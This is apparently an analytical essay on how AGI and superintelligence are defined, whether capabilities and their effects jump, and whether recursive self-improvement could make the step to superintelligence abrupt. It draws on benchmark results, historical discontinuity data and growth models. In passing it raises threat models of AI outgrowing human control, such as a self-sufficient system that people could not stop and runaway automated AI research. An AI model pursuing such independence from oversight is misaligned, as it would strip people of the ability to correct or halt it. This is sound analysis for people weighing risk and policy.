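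The continuum shows that an ordering is possible, but not where a real system falls on it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. They also note that a smooth overall score is compatible with uneven performance on particular tasks. They deliberately leave the boundaries of AGI and superintelligence imprecise, and suggest that society may go through a series of transformations instead of one large change when AGI arrives. A legislator who wanted duties to begin at superintelligence would still have to choose where on the continuum superintelligence starts.

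### Theorems and freelance projects

The definitions give conflicting answers for the systems of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and helped solve long-open problems. Astra does less well on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, a freelance test that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Fable 5.2 has since scored 41.3%, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts Astra at 20.8% and Fable 5.1 at 17.9%.

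Combining the achievements of different systems can exaggerate this contrast. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model, not Astra, produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Astra then formalised and verified it. But Astra's own results are uneven enough that it meets some of the definitions and not others.

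OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The freelance results are evidence that Astra and Fable 5.2 don't meet that definition, since neither matches professionals on most projects. On the 2023 levels, Astra would probably rank very high for some kinds of mathematics, but its freelance score is evidence against calling it a Competent AGI. Neither result would change Hendrycks and colleagues' score much, because that score caps mathematics at ten points and is not designed to measure specialised economic skills.

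*From AGI to ASI* suggests the opposite, because it compares systems with the median person. Someone with no professional training would probably complete fewer than a fifth of these projects to a professional standard, so Astra may already outperform the median person even at freelance work. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with Competent AGI in the 2023 levels, but that level compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For specialised work, the choice of comparison group could determine which tier a system is placed in.

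The result also depends on what counts as the system. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software that let it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. If a duty began at 80%, the same model would be below the threshold with the first program and above it with the second. A company deploying the model could therefore raise it above the threshold by choosing different software, even if the developer didn't change the model.

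Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) whether Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answered "almost". From a single request, the model wrote six games for a small keyboard that had no public programming instructions. It also recreated a university literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was childish. The model fixed such problems within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out. Weaknesses of taste and judgement may be harder for a supervisor to foresee than factual errors, because there is no obvious place to look for them.

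### Whether to keep the term AGI

After Astra's release in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test. One expert told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because the "G" stands for "general".

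The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that people should stop using the term AGI. Its many definitions differ over whether a system must match people or exceed them, and on which tasks. In her view, if AI had improved evenly, as a child does from preschool to university, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences would hardly have mattered. Because its abilities are uneven, it may meet some definitions years before others. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" that was useful as a direction when AI was far away from it but is misleading now that the best systems are inside it.

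Definitions of AGI differ widely. METR's short survey *AGI* lists one based on $100 billion in profits, which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly adopted, and another based on 10% growth in world output. METR uses the term for AI that can automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. A company might make $100 billion in profit from a system that could not do such projects, or much less from one that could.

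Toner would keep the term "superintelligence" for now, arguing that superintelligence is still far enough away for a vague term to be useful. The term may not stay useful, because DeepMind's two definitions of it already differ, and the difference will matter more as systems approach either standard.

There are also reasons to keep the term "AGI". Morris and colleagues defended the concept in 2023 because developers state it as their goal and people use it in predictions and in discussions of extreme risk. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with all of humanity's cognitive capabilities would be a historic and philosophical milestone. That milestone can be important even though people disagree about how to detect such a system.

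A more precise vocabulary could also keep the term useful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the 2023 levels with making generality and autonomy explicit, so that people can debate a stated level instead of a single threshold. But it notes that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, which leaves those decisions to the laboratory that wrote the levels. If a law adopted the levels as they stand, an AI developer could influence when its own duties began.

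Developers can also describe progress without using the term "AGI". In 2024 OpenAI gave its staff a list of five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. The list did not mention AGI, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, so readers could not tell which level OpenAI would count as AGI.

Toner recommends that people who expect AGI to bring a sudden change name the specific development that would cause it. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. Each would affect responsibility differently. Automated research could leave people less time to foresee and prevent harm. People could not stop a self-sufficient system by withholding energy and chips. A conscious system would raise the question of what people owe it. These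 changes could come years apart, and none has to happen when a system first matches people on most tasks.

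## Whether capability and its effects have jumped so far

Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps if inputs rise gradually. Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve, and that AI scores on broad tests rise smoothly. They say scores on single tasks sometimes leap, but almost never from guesswork to above 90% in one step. They also argue that the proposed mechanisms for a future jump seem weak. The plan can handle some surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general. A model that suddenly masters one skill will probably still lack others that it needs to cause severe harm.

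### Jumps in earlier technologies

Shah and colleagues expect few jumps in AI because thousands of researchers and billions of dollars go into improving it. The work is split into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks, or if several approaches can each contribute, their gains partly average out. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, which leaves fewer single ideas that could produce a jump.

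The main historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The researchers started with about ninety suggested cases of sudden technological change (AI Impacts, 2019). For the cases they pursued, they chose a measure, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day, and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump equaled. They called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it convincing.

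AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of ten or more years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14, caused by ten events, were both large and robust.

| Event | Quantity that jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
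| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. That is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends they studied had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend covered only two years.

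Shah and colleagues take the study as evidence that jumps are rare. But Katja Grace, one of the researchers, concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not very common. Grace had earlier taken the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that few existed, but the team later found many where it was not particularly looking.

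The study also doesn't test Shah and colleagues' main premise, which is about jumps relative to inputs, because AI Impacts measured jumps relative to time. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps are less likely when more effort goes into improving something. Nuclear weapons seem to count against the premise, since they came out of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But the project was presumably a sharp increase in spending on explosives research, so the jump may have been much smaller relative to inputs than relative to time. The study is therefore better evidence about how often technology surprises legislators than about whether the premise is true.

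Some of the jumps occurred because a second quantity, such as range, passed a minimum. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By the time they could, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Grace thinks people watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that missiles caused in 1957.

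A jump in one quantity often left related quantities almost unchanged. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. AI Impacts also found no abrupt fall in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, partly because treatment had already been improving quickly.

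Lasting changes in the speed of progress tended to coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in speed, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace considered this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a regulator who sees a jump should prepare for faster progress afterwards.

### Broad tests and single tasks

Shah and colleagues rely mainly on three studies from 2024 to support the claim that general capability rises smoothly. Owen predicted scores on broad collections of tests for models trained with ten times as much computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computation. Ruan and colleagues found that the main component behind eight common tests rose smoothly as training computation increased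 100,000-fold.

These results make a very large, general jump less likely, but they do not rule out surprises. An error of 20 points means a model expected to score 60% could score anywhere from 40% to 80%. The studies also provide little evidence about the reasoning models that began to appear late in 2024. Krakauer found that a single component explained less of the variation among those models, which is a tentative reason to doubt that general capability is still as predictable.

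Performance on single tasks is less predictable. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Shah and colleagues searched the literature on emergence and found that most reported leaps were no larger than 50 points, and that only a few went from chance to above 90%. GPT-3 made such a leap on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made one on Hindsight Neglect, a task researchers had picked because it tended to confuse language models. In both cases training computation had risen about tenfold or more, and nobody had measured performance at the levels in between.

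In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of the apparent leaps came from how researchers scored answers. Many tests gave credit only for an exact match, so an answer with one wrong digit scored the same as nonsense. When Schaeffer's team instead counted the wrong characters, performance improved more smoothly. They got a similar result on multiple-choice questions by scoring the probability a model gave each option. Ruan and colleagues later showed that results from smaller models could predict several of the abilities that Wei's team had called emergent.

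Researchers later also found limits to this explanation. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that accuracy on multiple-choice tests is harder to predict from general measures of training progress because it depends partly on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. Other tasks, such as writing a computer program that either passes its tests or fails, have no obvious form of partial credit.

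### Twenty steps in a row

Steady improvement can look like a jump, depending on what is measured. Suppose an AI agent must get 20 steps right to complete a task and cannot go back to correct a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the agent completes the task with probability p²⁰. Raising p from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from about 12% to 82%. The same improvement is therefore a gain of nine percentage points when measured by steps and about 70 when measured by completed tasks.

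The table shows what happens if the error rate on each step halves from one model to the next.

| Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 60% |
| 98.75% | 78% |

A developer that tested all five models would see rises of no more than about 24 points from one model to the next, but if it tested only the first and last, it would see the agent go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

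The leap in completed tasks may still be real. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may notice the smoother measure only after a leap has happened. A break-in to a computer network may do little damage if it fails at step 19 of 20. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack built by the UK AI Security Institute, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, even if others had been getting steadily further through it.

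Harm often depends on complete success, but partial success can help a developer foresee it. Developers can also run a model many times on the same task. One success in a thousand attempts shows that the ability is within reach, even though the model is not yet reliable. A developer with such results would find it hard to argue that the next model's success was unforeseeable.

Developers cannot always control when a model's abilities improve. Shah and colleagues warn that outsiders might find a better way to use a model that is already public, giving many people abilities that no one had tested for safety. GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from different supporting software was a jump of this kind, relative to the computation used for training.

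Of the mechanisms that could cause a future jump, Shah and colleagues take threshold effects most seriously. For example, many abilities might appear together once a model can reason coherently for long enough. They note that asking a model to write out its reasoning helps only once the model is large enough. But results with that technique rise smoothly on average as models grow, and the threshold is the size at which they overtake results without it. Other technologies also have thresholds and seldom jump, so Shah and colleagues expect the effect on AI to be minimal.

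This is probably the weakest part of their case. It relies on the historical rate of jumps, which Grace had revised upwards. Transatlantic flight also shows that a threshold can matter a great deal when a fast-improving method can't be used until it reaches some minimum. The evidence up to 2025 supports the narrower conclusion that average capability rose fairly predictably with inputs, while particular abilities sometimes appeared with little warning.

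### The case against sudden effects

Even if capability jumped, its effects might still be gradual. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They think businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has to spread through the economy before it can have much effect. Companies must develop useful products, train workers and reorganise, while governments must settle the rules. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread. They also expect workers to move to tasks that AI has not yet automated, so a system that outperformed people at most of today's jobs would not put everyone out of work at once.

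They apply similar reasoning to international power. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly, and they estimate that Chinese companies are at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They think a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first, so a lead of a few months matters little if adoption takes decades.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about catastrophic risk depends on distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do on a given task, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A model may be able to write excellent software without having access to the internet, money or laboratory equipment. People decide whether to give it that access, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect businesses to have strong reasons to keep adequate oversight, with regulation where those reasons are too weak.

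Finally, they argue that nobody could observe the arrival of AGI, whereas the builders of the atomic bomb knew they had succeeded when it exploded. A laboratory test would not show what a system could do in a real workplace, and people could apply a definition based on economic effects only after those effects had occurred.

These arguments are stronger against AGI as a threshold than against capability thresholds in general. A narrower capability, such as breaking into computers, could have a sudden effect even if people can't agree on when AGI has arrived. The argument from slow adoption also applies mainly to benefits. A hospital has to adopt AI to benefit from it, but an attacker can use AI against a hospital that has never adopted it.

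Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for AI that speeds up AI research without limit. They doubt this could happen, but accept that if it did, there might be "some discontinuities in impact" even while wider adoption remained slow. They want early warning systems for such a speed-up, and point out that AGI might arrive well before or well after it.

### Mathematics in 2026

Scores on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, seem at first to show a jump. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 if trends continued. Todd later acknowledged in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% by September.

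Other forecasters were less surprised. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% in a survey reported by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test. The result was 40.7%, already above Todd's estimate for 2026. Progress was slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace across their quantitative measures, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

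Past progress gives a more neutral baseline. The survey's starting score was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3 model, so the score rose by about 39 points in 2025, or 17 with o3. It then rose by 53 points in the first nine months of 2026. By AI Impacts' method, the September score was seven to eight months ahead of the trend of 39 points a year, or about two and a half years ahead of the trend of 17.

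This is a rough estimate, since a score that cannot exceed 100% will not follow a straight line for long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also announced a second version of the test in June 2026, so the scores may not be fully comparable. Even so, the rise falls far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a moderate jump. But AI Impacts was studying ships, bridges and explosives over centuries. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law, a capability that arrives two and a half years early could still arrive before the law is passed.

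The run of solved problems looks more abrupt. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists several cases from the summer. In May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In August OpenAI released results on ten more problems. On 6 October it published full or partial solutions to 372 problems.

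Part of that last increase came from publishing everything at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model. Other mathematicians received hundreds of papers on one day, however gradually the model had produced the results. A problem also stays open until someone completes a proof, even if earlier attempts came close.

The success rate was less dramatic than the total. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, so most required more than finding a single case that broke a rule. The paper very roughly estimates the average cost of a result at $100 to $1,000.

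Such totals matter because, as the mathematician Terence Tao has observed, people announce AI's successes and not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid this bias by giving five AI systems the same 68 open problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty from those associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system worked without human help on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. That result cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 6%, because the model and the problems were different.

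First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions are known but unpublished, found steadier improvement. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that in June the best model answered six or seven of ten questions correctly. In October, a system called ProofCouncil answered nine and Astra alone answered seven, each two more than in the previous round (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil uses Astra as its underlying model and answered two more questions than Astra alone, but it spent $1,888, about 52 times Astra's $36. With only ten new problems in each round, a gain of two could also be partly luck.

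In mathematics, the clearest jump was in the number of results published on a single day. Ability rose steeply and well ahead of many forecasts, but the controlled tests do not show that it skipped intermediate levels.

### Software security and productivity

Software security comes closer to showing a sudden effect. The number of serious software flaws disclosed each month rose sharply after Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. The highest monthly total before then was about 490, according to revised figures from Epoch AI. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, has alone identified more than 10,000. Epoch AI thinks that AI almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but that people may also have been looking harder. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a sudden increase in effort rather than in how many flaws an hour of searching could find.

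In October, two of these flaws caused an emergency for PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers had found both critical flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's maintainers released urgent fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, October 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

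The flaws were already in the software, and the danger became urgent because people suddenly learned of them. The disruption was also sudden, as large websites restricted access within days. Damage from attacks apparently did not jump. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026), attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation by 26 October. Website owners' defensive measures may have helped prevent it.

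The PHP emergency is modest evidence against the claim that no capability can have sudden effects. Neither the BBC nor Wikimedia had to adopt AI to be affected by it. But human decisions determined much of what happened, including the leak, the fixes and the restrictions on access, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, linked to Epoch AI data indicating that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Fable 5. Those data predate the emergency, but they suggest that the spike in known flaws had not yet produced a similar spike in harm.

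The emergency also changed people's responsibilities, even though no AI system had entered a new tier. Once the maintainers knew about the flaws, they had reason to fix them quickly. Once the fixes were public, a website owner who ignored them became easier to blame for a break-in. Both changes happened within days and would have been much the same if a person had found the flaws without AI.

Productivity figures give Kapoor and Narayanan their best support. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Over roughly the same period, AI went from solving about two-fifths of FrontierMath to almost all of it, and Stewart reported that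 near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. Neither change produced a visible jump in national productivity.

The productivity figure does not rule out that growth would have been slower without AI, or that a few industries made large gains that a national average hides. It also measures output rather than risk, and even a costly attack that closed thousands of websites for two days would barely affect a quarterly average. Low productivity growth is therefore weak evidence against sudden harm, though it is good evidence against a sudden economic transformation.

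## Whether self-improvement would make the step to superintelligence abrupt

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If each new system speeds up work on the next, superintelligence could follow AGI within months instead of decades, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion. Even if capabilities rose continuously, a steep enough rise would leave people as little time to act as a sudden jump would.

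### The argument and the early replies

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1959, in a passage that Shah and colleagues quote, that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He also expected little warning, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared some critical size. People would therefore go quickly from having no very good machines to having many superb ones.

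The prediction about warning has not held up well, because AI became useful to researchers long before it could replace them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Good's claim about feedback does not depend on that prediction.

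In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, named five factors that could make AI improve abruptly. In a cascade, one advance leads to the next. In a cycle, a step triggers its own repetition, as in a nuclear chain reaction. An insight is a single idea that makes a whole class of problems easier. In recursion, a system improves its own process for making improvements. The fifth factor is unknown unknowns. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's premise that self-improvement, once past a critical point, would reach superintelligence in weeks or less.

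The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky online that year, doubted that one project could race ahead of the rest of the world. He thought progress comes mainly from many small improvements that firms copy and trade. Still, he had argued in 2001 that explosive economic growth becomes highly plausible if machines can substitute for workers. The dispute was largely about where the growth would happen, which affects who would be responsible for it. If one laboratory pulls far ahead, its managers and its government hold most of the control, whereas no single firm can stop the process if thousands advance together.

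Paul Christiano replied in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is fairly good at it. That system would already have sped up research, so the feedback would strengthen gradually. Shah and colleagues similarly expect all five of Yudkowsky's factors to matter, but not to cause jumps relative to inputs.

### When feedback runs away

Automated research adds researchers, but the problems also get harder as the easy ones run out. Shah and colleagues compare these effects using a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

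(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, the amount of work it does with a given amount of computation, and t is time. The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. I is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much the growth rate rises with extra effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and λ is lower if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how quickly problems get harder as efficiency rises. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

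Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, c. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many automated researchers, so I = cA. Substituting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

If γ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so growth keeps accelerating. This happens when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. If r equals 1, growth continues at a steady rate. If r is less than 1, growth slows down, even though AI does all the research.

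If β = 1 and λ = 0.83, each doubling of efficiency makes problems twice as hard. It also doubles the number of researchers, but they get only 1.78 times as much done, so the next doubling takes about 12.5% longer. At λ = 1.2, they get 2.3 times as much done, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | λ = 0.83 | λ = 1.2 |
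|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.5 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth | 19.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 34.7 months | 3.4 months |
| First ten together | 18 years | 5.8 years |
| All later doublings together | No limit | 1.9 years |

At λ = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first one. Efficiency would then be infinite, which is impossible, so the model must fail before that point. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to bend the curve into an S shape well before then.

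Even runaway growth is continuous, and each doubling is only slightly quicker than the one before. Crossing the boundary at r = 1 also changes little at first. At λ = 1.01, growth technically runs away, but the full series of doublings takes about 145 times as long as the first doubling, and for many years nobody could distinguish the curve from steady growth.

### Estimates of the returns to research

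The best data come from computer chess, where a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 1.12, which includes values below 1, where growth fades, and values above 1, where it runs away. For the study's other fields, which were computer vision, linear programming, reinforcement learning and programs that solve logic problems, the median estimate was above 1, but the data were too poor for the difference from 1 to be statistically significant.

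Chan and colleagues cite more recent work by Ho and Whitfill that found higher central values for r, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research, again with great uncertainty. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

The main objection is that researchers need experimental hardware as well as ideas. The model includes only thinking, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its growth estimates too high. But holding hardware fixed lowers the estimates, since companies keep buying more. If progress depended equally on thinking and experimental hardware, and the hardware stayed fixed, doubling the number of automated researchers would raise effective research effort by only 41%. A λ of 1.2 would in effect fall to 0.6, and growth would fade.

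The need for experiments and long training runs could slow AI self-improvement, but how much is uncertain. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already learn much from small experiments, but nobody knows whether these will remain informative as models grow. Training also takes time, and the longest runs now last three months or more.

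Choosing experiments better could speed up progress, but Luuk argues that this gain has a limit. In Luuk's model, a system picks the best available experiment with some probability and otherwise picks at random. A system that picks the best one 90% of the time can progress at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, however many dead ends there are. In simulations, a system that always picked the best experiment needed 9.4 units of time in a digital field and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long. The model assumes that intelligence doesn't shorten the experiments themselves, which leaves out the possibility that a more intelligent system would invent quicker tests. The conclusion that experiments limit the speed of progress is still plausible for drugs or materials, but weaker for software, where tests can be very fast.

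People may also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of computation on those tasks. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, and everything else has to wait for them, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does its part instantly. If people do only a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times as fast. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones, and a steady rise in automation could produce a late surge in speed.

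Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, contrary to Good, even full automation does not guarantee an explosion. They estimate that for progress to accelerate with no growth in human labour or hardware, each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. On these estimates, self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026 but could begin soon.

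Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become rapidly better at optimising AI software without improving as quickly at law, medicine or management. That would be an abrupt advance in AI research, but it would not make a system superintelligent, because superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains.

### Four pathways and seven frictions

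Self-improvement is only one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. The pathways can operate at the same time, and progress on one can speed up the others.

Developers could continue to scale up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and software efficiency triples. Together, these multiply effective computation roughly tenfold a year. This growth is fast but fairly predictable. A new kind of algorithm would be much harder to predict, and Shah and colleagues concede that a large enough change of method could break their assumption of continuity.

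Many AGIs could also work together, as people do in a company or market, and achieve more than any of them could alone. This could happen quickly because people can copy software. Genewein and colleagues note that sustaining Moore's law, the growth in chip performance, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company might increase its automated researchers by a similar factor within hours by moving hardware from other work. This could look like a sudden advance in AI, though the immediate cause would be a manager's decision to move the hardware.

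In the fourth pathway, recursive improvement, AI can rewrite its own code, produce data, proofs and tools that later systems learn from, or divide work among specialists and reinvest the resources this saves. Genewein and colleagues think weak forms of this feedback are already under way, and that nobody yet understands it well enough to say whether it would lead to explosive growth or fade out.

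They list seven frictions that could slow these pathways, each with something that might offset it.

| Friction | What might offset it |
|---|---|
| Good new training data runs short | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Today's neural networks prove insufficient | New methods, which AI could help to find |
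| Research gets harder | More numerous and more capable AI researchers |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Groups of systems, or learning directly from the world |
| People cannot measure abilities beyond their own | AI that helps to design and run tests |
| Accidents, public opposition or laws slow development | Commercial and military competition |

The most speculative friction is that AI may struggle to form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. If new concepts require physical experiments, progress towards superintelligence might be no faster than ordinary science. But AI's recent mathematical results suggest that it can achieve a lot with existing concepts.

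Unlike the other frictions, deliberate slowdown is something people can choose, so governments and companies can be partly responsible for how fast the transition happens.

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that progress would stop exactly at human level. With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. They make an exception for an intelligence explosion, which they do not rule out. They also think there might be a series of upheavals instead of a single step change. If AI keeps accelerating, those upheavals could come close together.

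### The evidence of late 2026

Industry leaders have been more willing than researchers to say that self-improvement has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that leading AI developers believed machines were beginning to accelerate their own evolution. But Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had measured no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

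The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two accounts may be compatible. If research is getting harder, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress steady, as it would at r = 1. Where the accounts conflict, the October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave only a general judgement.

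Other laboratories may be further along. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had recently advanced at about twice their earlier rate. This is the strongest public sign of acceleration, though it covers one company over a short period. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

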